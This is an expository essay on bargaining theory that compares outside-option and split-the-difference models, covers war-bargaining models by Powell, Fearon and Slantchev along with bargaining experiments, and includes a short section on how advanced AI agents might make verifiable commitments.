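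A less reliable commitment is worth less. Suppose that after a refusal the leader attacks with probability p and otherwise goes back to bargaining, where the trailing party gets 0.4. If the rounds are short, refusing is worth 0.1p + 0.4(1 − p) to the trailing party, so the leader can claim

0.6 + 0.3p

When p is zero, this is the deal-me-out share. When p is one half, it is 0.75, and when p is one, it is 0.9. A leader that could only half convince the trailing party that its offer was final would thus get the share that split-the-difference predicts.

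The trailing party may also be able to commit itself. If it moves first and commits to giving no more than 0.61, the leader does better by accepting that amount than by attacking, which yields 0.6. But if both parties have committed, the leader to demanding 0.89 and the trailing party to keeping 0.39, their demands are incompatible and they fight.

Such extreme demands make a fight more likely. Each party would lose only 0.01 by standing firm against the other's commitment instead of giving in, so neither has much reason to avoid making a commitment of its own. If the leader demanded 0.8 instead, the trailing party would get 0.2 by giving in and only 0.1 by fighting. Because it would have more to lose, it would be less likely to make an equally firm commitment.

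### AI agents and conditional commitments

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers advanced AI agents that could bind themselves in ways people cannot. It suggests, for example, that developers could train an agent to keep a commitment and let others verify the commitment with interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings. An agent might also hand its decisions to a successor it has designed to bargain in a certain way.

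The model has two agents, Alice and Bob, and two phases. In the first phase, each can commit to rules for how it will bargain, find out what the other has committed to, or wait and prepare. This phase ends when each knows the complete program that the other will follow. They then report their demands and what they will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If they are incompatible, as when Alice insists on 50% and Bob on 70%, each does what it said it would do if the talks failed.

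In this model, attacking is a policy that an agent may already have committed to. The argument for the outside option principle depends on whether the leader would still prefer to attack when the time came. If the other side can verify the commitment, this preference no longer matters, so even an attack that would leave the leader worse off than an equal split can strengthen its position.

The agents can also make conditional demands. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than 50%. A trailing party could protect itself with a similar rule. If it committed to fight unless it got at least 0.25, and the leader learned this before committing to anything, the leader would do best to demand 0.75.

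The leader might try to prevent this by refusing to learn what the trailing party had committed to. DiGiovanni describes such a move for an agent that is not yet ready to make the commitment it wants. The agent blocks incoming information to try to show the other agent that an early commitment can't influence it. But the other agent may do the same, and both may then commit to incompatible demands.

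DiGiovanni's model allows for conflict even between very capable agents, because it does not assume that they will reach a Nash equilibrium or predict each other's commitments correctly. It does not predict what share each agent will get. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information, but a real leader and trailing party might not meet these conditions. DiGiovanni calls these assumptions non-trivial but expects that relaxing them would not change which ways of preventing conflict look most promising.

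### Pretending to be obstinate

A party that cannot bind itself may still pretend to be obstinate, like the rational parties in Abreu and Pearce's model. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, explain why some rational parties do this in equilibrium if a few negotiators never accept less than a fixed demand. If no rational party imitated these negotiators, anyone who made such a demand would have to be obstinate. A rational opponent with no outside option would then give in, so a rational party would gain by imitating them. When some rational parties do imitate them, agreement can be delayed while each side waits for the other to give in.

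Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, show that outside options can remove the incentive to imitate an obstinate party. If each party would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand, a rational party will never give in to such a demand, so imitating an obstinate party has no benefit. They prove that in the unique equilibrium, each rational party reveals that it is rational as soon as possible. They reach a similar conclusion when only one party has an option, or when the options become available only later.

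The option can matter even if it is too small to change the deal between two rational parties. In an example from Heggedal and colleagues, δ is 0.9 and an obstinate party demands 70% of the total. Its opponent could leave and get a third of the total. This is too little to be binding but more than the 30% the obstinate party would leave it, so a rational opponent would leave instead of giving in. Two rational parties therefore agree at once to split the total 53% to 47%.

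In the main example, this protects the leader far more than the trailing party. The trailing party gains nothing by pretending that it will never accept less than 0.5, because the leader can seize 0.6 instead. But if the leader pretends that it will never accept less than 0.85, the trailing party would rather give in and keep 0.15 than fight and keep 0.1.

Compte and Jehiel's result does not rule out this kind of bluff, because it applies only when leaving is better than giving in. Heggedal and colleagues add that rational parties still have a reason to imitate more moderate obstinate demands, which can cause delay. The predictions also require both parties to know how common each kind of obstinacy is, and a trailing party that has never dealt with a leader like this one may have no good way to judge how common each kind is.

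The leader's opponent could still make it harder for the leader to bluff by increasing what it would keep after an attack. If it could protect 0.3 of the total instead of 0.1, while the leader could still seize 0.6, it would rather fight than give in to any demand above 0.7. Under deal-me-out, the extra protection would not change the shares.

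## Whether taking by force is the same as walking away

When Mohan walks away from Aruna and buys another house, Aruna still has her house. A leader that attacks also ends the talks, but it takes part of what the parties were dividing. The proof of the outside option principle doesn't use the source of an option's value, so by that reasoning it makes no difference whether the leader takes its 0.6 from the trailing party or earns it elsewhere.

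The source of an outside option's value still matters in practice. Whatever one party seizes, the other loses, so when one party's option is worth more, the other's is worth less. Victory is usually uncertain. A war can also last long enough for the parties to keep bargaining while they fight. And a party that will be able to take more next year may not keep a deal it signs today.

### Powell's model

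Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996) adds the use of force to Rubinstein's alternating-offers game. The two parties receive something in every round while they bargain. If the leader gets a flow of q and the trailing party gets b − q, a deal would raise their combined flow from b to 1. If b is already 1, as when two states dispute a border, the parties have nothing to gain jointly and are bargaining only over who gets what.

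A party that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer a round later, or end the game, as in the game with an outside option. Here, a party ends the game by trying to impose a settlement. The leader then wins everything with probability p, and the trailing party does so with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs the leader c1 and the trailing party c2, whoever wins. Both parties know p, but each knows only its own cost.

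If value is linear, force is worth p − c1 to the leader and 1 − p − c2 to the trailing party. The main example fits this model if p is 0.75 and each party's cost is 0.15, which gives 0.6 and 0.1.

Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it would rather impose a settlement than accept what it would be offered in the same game without force. In a companion article, *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), he compares force with the status quo instead. The two definitions are equivalent when b is 1, because without the threat of force neither party would give up anything it already has.

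At most one party can be dissatisfied with the status quo. The leader is dissatisfied if p − c1 is more than q, and the trailing party is dissatisfied if 1 − p − c2 is more than 1 − q. If both were true, adding the two inequalities would make 1 − c1 − c2 greater than 1, which is impossible because fighting is costly. A buyer and a seller, by contrast, can both have better offers elsewhere. The proof assumes that p is the same whoever attacks, so it does not cover the case in which each party gains an advantage by striking first.

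If the parties know each other's costs, the result is the outside option principle, and there is no war.

### Why the satisfied party in effect makes one final offer

War becomes possible when the trailing party doesn't know the leader's cost of fighting, because it may then risk an offer that turns out to be too low.

The rules allow the leader to answer a low offer with a counteroffer, but Powell proves that a dissatisfied leader never does. Suppose some dissatisfied leaders made a certain counteroffer, and consider the one among them with the lowest cost of fighting. The trailing party would know from the counteroffer that it faced nobody tougher than this leader, so it would never offer more than force is worth to this leader. Waiting could therefore get this leader no more than attacking now, and it would have to live with an arrangement it dislikes in the meantime, so it would do better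 to attack at once. This rules out every such counteroffer, so a dissatisfied leader either accepts the trailing party's offer or fights. A leader that makes a counteroffer reveals that it would not fight, so the trailing party has no reason to concede anything to it.

Suppose that p is 0.75, the trailing party would get 0.1 from a war, and neither party receives anything until they agree. As far as the trailing party knows, the leader's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3. Force is then worth between 0.45 and 0.75 to the leader, and 0.6 on average. If the trailing party offers x within this range, the leader accepts with probability (x − 0.45)/0.3, so the trailing party can expect

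0.1 + (0.9 − x)(x − 0.45)/0.3

The trailing party's expected payoff is highest, at 0.269, when it offers the leader x = 0.675. The leader then attacks one time in four. An offer of 0.75 would rule out war but leave the trailing party with only 0.25.

A leader that could get 0.6 by force therefore gets 0.675, halfway between the deal-me-out share and the split-the-difference share. It gains the extra 0.075 only because the trailing party can't tell it apart from tougher leaders.

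The claim that the leader never makes a counteroffer depends on when it may attack. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, point out that in Powell's game a party can go to war only in a round in which the other side makes the offer. This leads to an odd result even when both costs are known. Suppose that b is 1, δ is 0.9, and the leader already has 0.3 but could get 0.6 by fighting. If the leader makes the first offer, it gets only 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.57, because it can't attack until the next round and the trailing party is happy to keep its 0.7 until then.

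Leventoğlu and Tarar change the rule so that either party can attack in any round. Both sides then have some bargaining power. In some equilibria, a leader that receives a low offer makes a counteroffer, which the trailing party accepts without war. These equilibria exist unless the leader is very impatient. They seem closer to many real crises. In 1911, Germany demanded the entire French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco, and after several rounds of offers it settled for considerably less without a fight. So Powell's model supports the outside option principle partly because of a rule about timing, as the bazaar does.

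### When talks are most likely to break down

Powell wanted to settle an old dispute in international relations about when war is least likely. One school holds that it is when two states are equally strong, because neither dares to demand much. The other holds that it is when one state is much stronger, because the weaker one will give way. Both effects are real, and they work against each other, because a state that gets weaker becomes more willing to accept any given demand but also faces larger demands.

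In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on how far power is out of line with the existing division. He works out a case in which b is 1, value is linear, and each party thinks the other's cost could be anything from 0 to 1. Let g be the gap between p and q, whichever is larger. The probability of war is then

g − g² if g is at most one half

1/4 if g is more than one half

With p at 0.75, the probability of war is zero if the leader already has 0.75 of the total. It is 0.09 if the leader has 0.65, 0.19 if it has 0.5, and 0.25 if it has 0.25 or less. When the existing division matches the expected outcome of a war, neither party can gain enough by fighting to cover its costs. If a deal would also increase the total, the share that matters is the one the leader would get by bargaining without force. In this model, a strong lead is therefore dangerous only when it has grown faster than the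 leader's share.

A similar result holds for lawsuits. Before a trial, the defendant is paying nothing, and only the plaintiff can gain by going to trial. A stronger case for the plaintiff moves the likely verdict further from the status quo and either raises the chance of a trial or leaves it unchanged. This contradicts George Priest and Benjamin Klein's earlier claim that clear-cut cases are the least likely to go to trial.

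Powell finds that the risk of war is lowest when the division of benefits matches the distribution of power, whether the parties are risk-neutral or risk-averse. But if they are risk-averse and differ enough in other ways, a wider gap between power and benefits does not always mean a higher risk. He suggests that historical studies reached conflicting conclusions about equal and unequal power because they generally did not account for the existing division of benefits, which he admits is hard to measure.

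### Fearon's range of acceptable deals

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon described the same situation without first specifying who makes offers and when. As Leventoğlu and Tarar explain, the leader prefers any share above p − c1 to a war, and the trailing party prefers any deal that gives the leader less than p + c2. The deals that both prefer to war therefore run from

p − c1 to p + c2

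In the main example, this range goes from 0.6 to 0.9. Its width is the combined cost of fighting, 0.3. Since war always costs something, the range always exists. Fearon asked why states ever fail to find a deal within it.

The deal the parties reach within the range depends on how they bargain. In Fearon's model, one side makes a single offer and the other must accept it or fight. If the trailing party makes the offer, the leader gets 0.6. If the leader makes it, the leader gets 0.9. If they split the difference, the leader gets the midpoint, p + (c2 − c1)/2. When the two costs are equal, as they are here, the midpoint is p, so each party gets what it could expect to win in a war that cost nothing.

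Powell's model picks a point in the range by looking at what the leader would get without force. If that share is already in the range, nobody can credibly threaten war and the share stands. If it is outside, the deal moves to the nearest end. When b is 1 and the rounds are short, the leader's shares are as follows:

| Leader's share under the status quo | Dissatisfied party | Leader's share in Powell's model | Split-the-difference |
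|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Leader | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | Neither | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | Trailing party | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The existing division has no effect on the share in the last column, because a war would put everything at stake again.

The rules for making offers also affect the risk of war. In an earlier model by Fearon, one state seizes something and the other must accept the loss or go to war to reverse it. Powell reports that the probability of war in that model does not depend on the balance of power. The reason may be the same as in the flat part of Powell's own formula, where the trailing party offers more than the status quo. There, its offer rises by as much as p does, so the chance that the leader refuses stays the same.

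### When victory is uncertain

So far, a 75% chance of winning everything has been worth as much as a certain share of 0.75, before costs. A party that dislikes risk values that chance less. Suppose that both parties value a share at its square root, that the leader would win a war with probability 0.8, and that fighting costs nothing. Having everything is worth 1 and having nothing 0, so the war is worth 0.8 to the leader, the same as a certain share of 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. Economists call 0.64 the certainty equivalent of the war. The war is worth 0.2 to the trailing party, the same as a certain share of 0.04.

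The two certainty equivalents add up to 0.68, so the parties could gain the remaining 0.32 by agreeing, even though the war would destroy nothing. If both parties were risk-neutral, this gain would disappear, and both views would give the leader 0.8.

Under the outside option principle, the trailing party has to offer the leader only 0.64. If the fight is the disagreement point, the Nash solution is the x that maximizes

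(√x − 0.8)(√(1 − x) − 0.2)

The maximum is at about 0.82. The leader gets more than the 0.8 it could expect to win on average, because the trailing party has almost nothing to fall back on and is keener to avoid the gamble. Other chances of victory give these results:

| Leader's chance of victory | Certainty equivalents | Leader's share if the fight is an outside option | Leader's share if the fight is the disagreement point |
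|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 and 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 and 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 and 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Under the outside option principle, a leader with a 70% chance of taking everything by force gets no more than an equal split, because it would rather have half for certain. Its strength affects the split only if its chance of victory is above 71%.

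The trailing party's dislike of risk matters only if war is the disagreement point. Suppose the leader is indifferent to risk and still has an 80% chance of winning, while the trailing party still values a share at its square root. The leader gets 0.8 if war is an outside option and 0.89 if it is the disagreement point. In the second case the trailing party gets 0.11, little more than half of the 0.2 it would win on average by fighting.

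These figures assume that the whole total is at stake in one gamble. A party that is indifferent to small risks might still be averse to a gamble in which it could lose its entire long-term future. This aversion would weaken the leader's threat if the leader had it, but would strengthen the leader's position under split-the-difference if only the trailing party had it.

### When the parties bargain while they fight

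In Powell's and Fearon's models, war is a lottery that ends the talks. Most real wars end in a negotiated settlement, so several later models have the parties fight while they bargain. Slantchev (2002), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model*, credits R. Harrison Wagner with first using Rubinstein's game this way, in 2000. Wagner proposed a version in which the war could end by chance after any refused offer, but did not solve it.

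In Powell's 2004 model, the parties decide whether to fight after an offer is refused. An attack may settle the dispute, or both sides may lose something and continue bargaining. Slantchev remarks that this essentially makes the war's outcome an inside option, or impasse payoff. Even so, Powell found that his earlier results generally held.

Slantchev's own model connects force with the disagreement point more directly. Two states fight over a number of military objectives, such as forts. After every refused offer they fight a battle, and the winner takes one objective. A state that takes them all imposes its terms. Until then, both receive a reduced income. In Slantchev's example there are ten objectives, the first state wins each battle with probability 0.4, and δ is 0.95. The states settle at once on these terms:

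| Objectives held by the first state | Payoffs from fighting to the end | First state's share if it proposes | First state's share if the other proposes | Split-the-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 and 0.742 | 0.204 | 0.191 | 0.198 |
| 6 | 0.270 and 0.556 | 0.359 | 0.355 | 0.357 |
| 9 | 0.658 and 0.241 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

The first state's share, averaged over who makes the offer, is exactly what split-the-difference predicts. Slantchev doesn't point this out, but it follows from his equations. The gap between the two states' shares at any stage depends on the gap in their wartime incomes and the gap they expect after the next battle. The gap between their payoffs from fighting to the end follows the same rule, and both gaps have the same value once one side has won, so they are equal at every stage of the war.

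The payoff from fighting fully affects the deal because refusing an offer leads straight to the next battle. In the earlier formula for the impasse payoff, the war determines both the income and the risk of a sudden end. The result is unique only if strategies depend solely on the current military position. If the states can also react to past offers, the Nash equilibria in Slantchev's model include every deal that both states prefer to fighting to the end, which is the same range as Fearon's.

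This also affects talks held before a war. Suppose the leader attacks and the war continues until the parties agree, but they can keep making offers during it, as in Slantchev's model. If they settle almost at once, the war wastes almost nothing, and the leader gets 0.75 from attacking instead of 0.6. The trailing party therefore has to offer 0.75 to prevent the attack. The leader is still using an outside option, but the option is now worth the split-the-difference share.

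An attack usually destroys something before anyone can negotiate. If the first blow wastes w of the 0.3 that a full war would waste, the parties can save only the rest by settling afterwards. The trailing party then has to offer

0.6 + (0.3 − w)/2

This is 0.75 if the first blow wastes nothing, 0.7 if it wastes 0.1, and 0.6 if it does all the damage. The change is greater for a leader that could get only 0.4 from a full war. It would never start a war that it had to finish, but its threat to attack would be credible if it could start one with little waste and settle for 0.65. A leader planning one decisive seizure is closer to the case in which the first blow does all the damage (w = 0.3).

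The calculation assumes that neither party can stop fighting without a deal. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) lets both parties choose whether to fight after each refused offer, and assumes that fighting only imposes costs on them. In one kind of equilibrium, their impasse payoffs again serve as the disagreement point, so if they keep the peace during the talks, that point is the status quo.

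But a party can also use its ability to hurt the other, even though fighting gains it nothing directly. Suppose the status quo gives each party 0.5. By fighting, the trailing party can hold the leader down to 0.4 for as long as the talks last, and the leader can hold the trailing party down to 0.1. If both are very patient, and equally so, Slantchev's formulas allow equilibria in which the leader gets anything from 0.45 to 0.7. The leader can hurt the trailing party for one round and still make a deal in the next, whereas the policeman's threat to report the thief was empty because carrying it out would have ended the talks.

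Slantchev shows that the parties may fight for several rounds even when they know everything about each other. Neither makes a serious offer early because the other would respond by switching to the worst deal the offerer could get. Both would be better off settling sooner on the same terms. The model shows that such a war is possible, but it doesn't predict which of its many equilibria the parties would choose.

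### When power is shifting

All of these models assume that a deal, once made, lasts. Powell drops this assumption in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. The parties in his model divide a flow of benefits and can agree on how to share this year's, but they cannot bind themselves to any division in later years. If one of them grows stronger, it can demand a new deal.

Suppose that this year's benefits are worth 0.05 of the total and all later benefits 0.95. A war today would give the leader 0.3 and the trailing party 0.4. From next year on, the leader's technology will be better, and a war would give it 0.6 of what is left and the trailing party 0.1. Even if the leader promises never to use its new strength to ask for more, next year it will not accept less than 0.6 of what is left, because it will be able to get that much by attacking.

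The leader can therefore credibly offer at most all of this year's benefits and 0.4 of everything after that. This comes to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43, slightly more than the 0.4 that the trailing party could get by fighting now, so peace is possible. If the leader could seize 0.7 next year, the most it could credibly offer today would fall to 0.335. The trailing party would then attack today, even though it knows exactly what the leader wants and how strong the leader will be.

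Powell's general condition for this kind of war is that the shift in power exceeds the gain from agreement. The shift is the present value of what the rising party could get by force next year, minus what it could get by force now. If the leader can seize 0.3 now and 0.7 next year, the shift is 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.365, which is more than the 0.3 that a war would waste. If the leader's prospects instead rose from 0.3 to 0.7 in ten equal yearly steps, the first year's shift would be only 0.023, and the leader could promise enough to keep the peace.

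Whether 0.43 is really on offer depends on how the parties will bargain next year. Take the milder case again, in which a war next year would give them 0.6 and 0.1:

| How the parties will bargain next year | Trailing party's share next year | Most it can expect from peace today |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Split-the-difference | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| The leader makes a final offer | 0.10 | 0.145 |

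Only deal-me-out gives the trailing party more than the 0.4 it could get by fighting now. If a rule gives the leader half of the gain once it has pulled ahead, the trailing party may start a war before that happens. A war now would give the leader only 0.3, so it would prefer to commit in advance to taking less.

Powell turned to this explanation partly because private information seems to explain long wars poorly. Citing Fearon, he notes that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and by then both sides should know each other's strength fairly well. The usual models of private information also imply that a state would always rather make concessions than fight if it knew what the other side would accept. This is hard to reconcile with Britain's attitude to Germany after the occupation of Czechoslovakia in 1939.

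The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. The strongest statistical support comes from American state politics, where studies by Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh found, for example, that Democrats were more likely to impose binding procedures on state agencies when they expected to lose power soon. Powell concedes that these findings have limited relevance where no strong institutions exist. He also admits that a shift larger than the whole gain from agreement may seem implausible, since a party that sees its position slipping can spend more on arms. A sudden technological breakthrough might be harder to offset with such spending, but his examples do not test that.

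The same problem can stop a party from cooperating even if nobody would fight. In another of Powell's models, the party in power decides whether to invest in raising next year's total. Suppose each year's total is 1 and an investment of 0.1 would raise next year's total to 1.3. A party with an even chance of staying in power expects to gain 0.15, more than the 0.1 invested, so it invests. If the investment also lowers its chance of staying in power to 0.4, its expected payoff next year rises only from 0.5 to 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52, so it refuses. A trailing party might turn down a profitable joint project for the same reason if it would help the leader pull further ahead.

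Anything that lets the rising party pay more in advance makes an early war less likely. Powell mentions borrowing and help from third parties. If the leader will be able to seize 0.7, it would need another 0.065 of the total today. It could borrow this against its future gains, but the lender would face the same problem as the trailing party, because next year the leader might be strong enough to refuse to repay.

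## What experiments and wage data show

Bargaining models assume that each party works out what it would gain by refusing an offer and acts accordingly. Laboratory experiments can test how closely people follow this behavior, because the experimenter sets the amount to be divided and tells both players what each will get without a deal. Wage data involve much larger stakes, but researchers know less about what each side expects if the talks fail.

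### Chosen exits and forced breakdowns

An experiment that separates the two views must give one player a valuable alternative. Suppose two players divide a total of 1 by alternating offers, with short rounds, and one of them can leave for a fixed payment, leaving the other with nothing. If the payment is 0.3, the player who can leave gets 0.65 under split-the-difference and 0.5 under deal-me-out. If it is 0.6, the predictions are 0.8 and 0.6.

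In their 1989 experiment, Binmore and colleagues found that deal-me-out performed well compared with split-the-difference. This supports the second view in a game with explicit offers and an exit that a player has to choose, which is where the view's assumptions are most likely to hold.

A preference for equal division could produce much the same result. When the players are equally patient, the deal-me-out outcome is always the acceptable deal closest to an equal split. Subjects who only wanted the most equal split they could get would therefore behave as the principle predicts, even if they never considered whether a threat was credible.

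Experiments can separate the effect of bargaining power from a liking for equality by keeping the payments the same and changing how the talks end. In *Do people exploit their bargaining power?*, Binmore, Morgan and colleagues (1991) compared an exit that a player chooses with a breakdown that the rules force on both players. In theory, an alternative worth 0.3 of the total adds nothing to a player's share if she has to choose to leave, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.65 if a forced breakdown is the only reason to settle. A liking for equality would give her half in both versions.

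Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, describe a larger experiment by Kahn and Murnighan (1993). Kahn and Murnighan varied five features of an alternating-offers game, with two settings for each: the discount factor, the chance of breakdown, the second mover's outside option, whether one player could opt out unilaterally, and who moved first. The 32 combinations had 16 different equilibrium predictions.

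On average, behaviour changed in the direction the theory predicted, but by less. When the theory predicted a change of 0.10, the average change was between 0.048 and 0.088, depending on whether Kahn and Murnighan measured opening demands or final payoffs, and for which player. These figures combine all five features, so they do not show whether subjects treated a chosen exit differently from a breakdown. But they suggest that exact predictions such as 0.6 or 0.75 will overstate the effect of changing the rules.

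A valuable outside option can also prevent a deal that would benefit both players. *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Prouix and colleagues, 1995) examines a game in which the first player claims a share while the second either claims a share too or opts out for a fixed payment. If the second player opts out, the first gets nothing. If both make claims that don't exceed the total, each gets their claim plus half of anything left over. If the claims exceed the total, both get nothing.

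Suppose the second player can get 0.6 of the total by opting out. If the first player claims 0.4 and she claims 0.6, neither can gain by choosing differently. But if she expects him to claim 0.5, she does better to opt out, and 0.4 of the total is lost. Once she opts out, he gets nothing whatever he claims, so he has no reason to lower his claim. In the alternating-offers game, she would hear his offer before deciding, and he would know that he had to offer her at least 0.6. The difference matters for a leader that must decide whether to attack before it knows what the trailing party would concede.

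### How much a better alternative is worth

Anbarci and Feltovich ran an experiment to measure how much players' shares change when their no-deal payoffs change. On the first view, a player's share rises by half of any increase in her own no-deal payoff and falls by half of any increase in her opponent's, so the sizes of the two effects add up to 1. If players ignored their no-deal payoffs, the sum would be 0.

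The 176 subjects, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, earned their no-deal payoffs, the money each would keep if bargaining failed. In each round they spent five minutes using a key to turn strings of letters into numbers, and earned £0.15 for each correct string. One member of each pair had shorter strings and usually earned more. The two then bargained over £10, and both knew the total and each other's no-deal payoffs. In nearly a quarter of the pairs, one player had earned more than £5, so an equal split would have left that player with less than no deal.

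Half of the subjects played Nash's demand game, in which each player makes a single demand. The other half had two minutes to exchange as many proposals as they liked, and either player could accept any proposal the other had made. If time ran out or either player pressed a button to end the talks, both received their no-deal payoffs.

These negotiations are not a fair test of the outside option principle, even though a player could choose to leave. The £10 did not shrink during the two minutes, and players who kept refusing each other's offers got their no-deal payoffs at the deadline. Those payoffs are therefore disagreement payoffs, so even a supporter of the second view should expect the players to split the difference.

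For the pairs that reached agreement, the sums of the two effects were as follows. The last column gives the sum if the players had instead followed deal-me-out:

| Game | Stronger player's no-deal payoff | Measured sum | 95% confidence interval | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single demands | Below half | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.46 | 1 | 0 |
| Single demands | Above half | 0.72 | 0.55 to 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
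| Open negotiation | Below half | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.88 | 1 | 0 |
| Open negotiation | Above half | 0.87 | 0.72 to 1.02 | 1 | 1 |

When the stronger player could keep more than half, deal-me-out would give her her no-deal payoff. Her share would rise one-for-one with that payoff and would not depend on her opponent's, so the sum would again be 1. The high figures in those rows are therefore compatible with both views.

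The rows below half are more informative. In open negotiation, the players clearly responded to alternatives that should not matter under deal-me-out, but less than split-the-difference predicts. In the weak lead, where the no-deal payoffs are 0.4 and 0.1, a sum of 0.68 would give the leader about 0.60, compared with 0.65 under split-the-difference and 0.5 under deal-me-out. With single demands, the leader would get 0.54.

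A mixture of delay and breakdown could produce an intermediate figure like this in the alternating-offers game, but these players lost nothing by delaying before the deadline. Risk aversion does not explain the shortfall either. Anbarci and Feltovich showed in earlier work that the two effects should still add up to 1 or more under two standard forms of risk aversion.

They also doubt that the short deadline explains it. Two thirds of the players who failed to agree in open negotiation made no proposal in the last 30 seconds. In another experiment they cite, players with 90 seconds divided the money much as players with ten minutes did, but failed to agree more often.

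Earlier experiments also found that players respond less than predicted to changes in their no-deal payoffs. In 2013, Anbarci and Feltovich randomly assigned no-deal payoffs between 5% and 45% of the total. Players responded about 40% as much as predicted when each made a single demand, and 60% as much in open negotiation. In 2007, Fischer and colleagues let each player submit an ambitious demand and a more modest one to fall back on if the ambitious demands were incompatible. Players adjusted both demands by roughly three quarters of the predicted amount.

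People seem to respect an advantage only a little more when its holder has earned it. The experiment with earned payoffs and the one with random payoffs had similar results, though they also differed in other ways. A later experiment by Feltovich compared earned and assigned payoffs directly and found that bargaining was slightly more responsive to payoffs the players had earned. A leader that developed its technology by its own efforts may therefore get little extra deference for having done so.

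### The pull of equal division

Equal splits account for much of the shortfall in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment. When neither player's no-deal payoff was above half, 42% of agreements in open negotiation and 54% in the demand game were exactly equal. When one player's no-deal payoff was above half, the figures fell to 8% and 5%.

Suppose the 42% of pairs that split equally ignored their alternatives and every other pair split the difference exactly. The sum of the two effects would be 0.58, within the confidence interval for open negotiation. The same calculation for the demand game gives 0.46, almost twice the measured 0.25, so in that game even players who did not split equally must have made little use of their alternatives.

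Players in the demand game cannot talk, so each has to guess what the other will ask for. An equal split is attractive because half is the easiest guess. Players often guessed wrong, though, and 38% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 20% in open negotiation. On average, the stronger players asked for 0.56 and the weaker ones for 0.48, which adds up to more than the total.

The average gain from agreement in this experiment was 0.31 of the total, close to the 0.3 in the main example. In the models with fully informed parties and a single equilibrium, nobody wastes this gain, yet one pair in five did so even when the players could exchange offers freely and knew each other's alternatives. A leader should therefore not treat a peaceful share of 0.6 or 0.75 as the average outcome, because there is some chance of no deal.

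People seem to prefer an exactly equal split to other moderate demands. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 2001 experiment by Güth and colleagues in which one player made a take-it-or-leave-it demand for either 85% of the total or one other share. Players demanded 85% much less often when the other share was exactly 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. If they had only wanted to avoid a very unequal division, 45% and 55% should have worked nearly as well.

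People who receive offers also judge them by what else the other player could have proposed. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, they rejected a demand for 80% of the money much more often when the other player could have asked for 50% than when the only alternative was to demand everything. On either view of bargaining, a player who wants only money should accept the remaining 20% in both cases.

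People sometimes divide money equally even when the stronger player loses a lot by doing so. In 1982, Hoffman and Spitzer had pairs bargain face to face. Without a deal, one player could keep about 80% of the total and the other would get little or nothing. Many pairs still split the total equally, so the stronger player gave up about 30% of it. Under both views, this should not happen, because a player never gets less than her alternative. Anbarci and Feltovich suspect that the players split equally because they were not anonymous and had to sign a joint record of any deal.

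Hoffman and Spitzer tried to weaken this effect in 1985. They had some of the stronger players win their position in a game of skill, and told some that it was acceptable to use their advantage. The instructions made more difference than the game. Even with both, the stronger players on average got less from bargaining than they could have had without a deal.

A wish to divide equally can also prevent a deal. If a leader could seize 0.6 and the trailing party insisted that only an equal split was fair, the talks could break down even though both knew that giving the leader 0.6 would prevent an attack.

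### Players who can fight

In most of these experiments, the no-deal payoff was a fixed sum of money. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) studied players with different fighting strengths who had to fight if they failed to agree. A mediator proposed a division in one version of the game, and the players made their own demands in another.

When the players made their own demands, the deals reflected their unequal strengths, but a bigger imbalance made conflict more likely. Herbst and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about what the other player will do. Half is an obvious demand for two equally strong players, but when one is much stronger, both may agree that the stronger should get more and still disagree about how much.

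*The Role of Power Imbalance for the Emergence of Conflict*, a summary from Goethe University Frankfurt, reports that when players reached a peaceful deal, the weaker one often received almost the entire gain from avoiding the fight. The same split in the main example would give the leader little more than 0.6 and the trailing party almost 0.4.

This is close to deal-me-out and far from the 0.75 that split-the-difference gives the leader. It is the most direct experimental support for the claim that a stronger party may gain little from a peaceful deal beyond what it could take by force. But a preference for equal division could again explain the result. A stronger player who wants to be generous, or who expects the other to insist on about half, would also ask for little more than the value of fighting.

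The weaker player's good result applies only to the pairs that reached a deal. Suppose that the weaker player in the main example gets 0.4 in a deal and 0.1 in a fight. If, for illustration, half of the talks end in a fight, it gets 0.25 on average, the same as from a guaranteed split-the-difference deal. Demanding most of the gain can therefore leave the weaker player worse off than splitting the difference if it makes a fight much more likely.

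When the mediator proposed the division, the likelihood of conflict did not depend on the balance of power. Powell's model would predict this if the proposed shares tracked the players' strength, because the gap between power and shares would then stay the same. But according to the Goethe University Frankfurt summary, the weaker player started the conflict more often, although it was less likely to win. It may have resented a small share or overestimated its chances. Powell's model rules out both, because it assumes that players care only about getting the larger payoff and know the odds.

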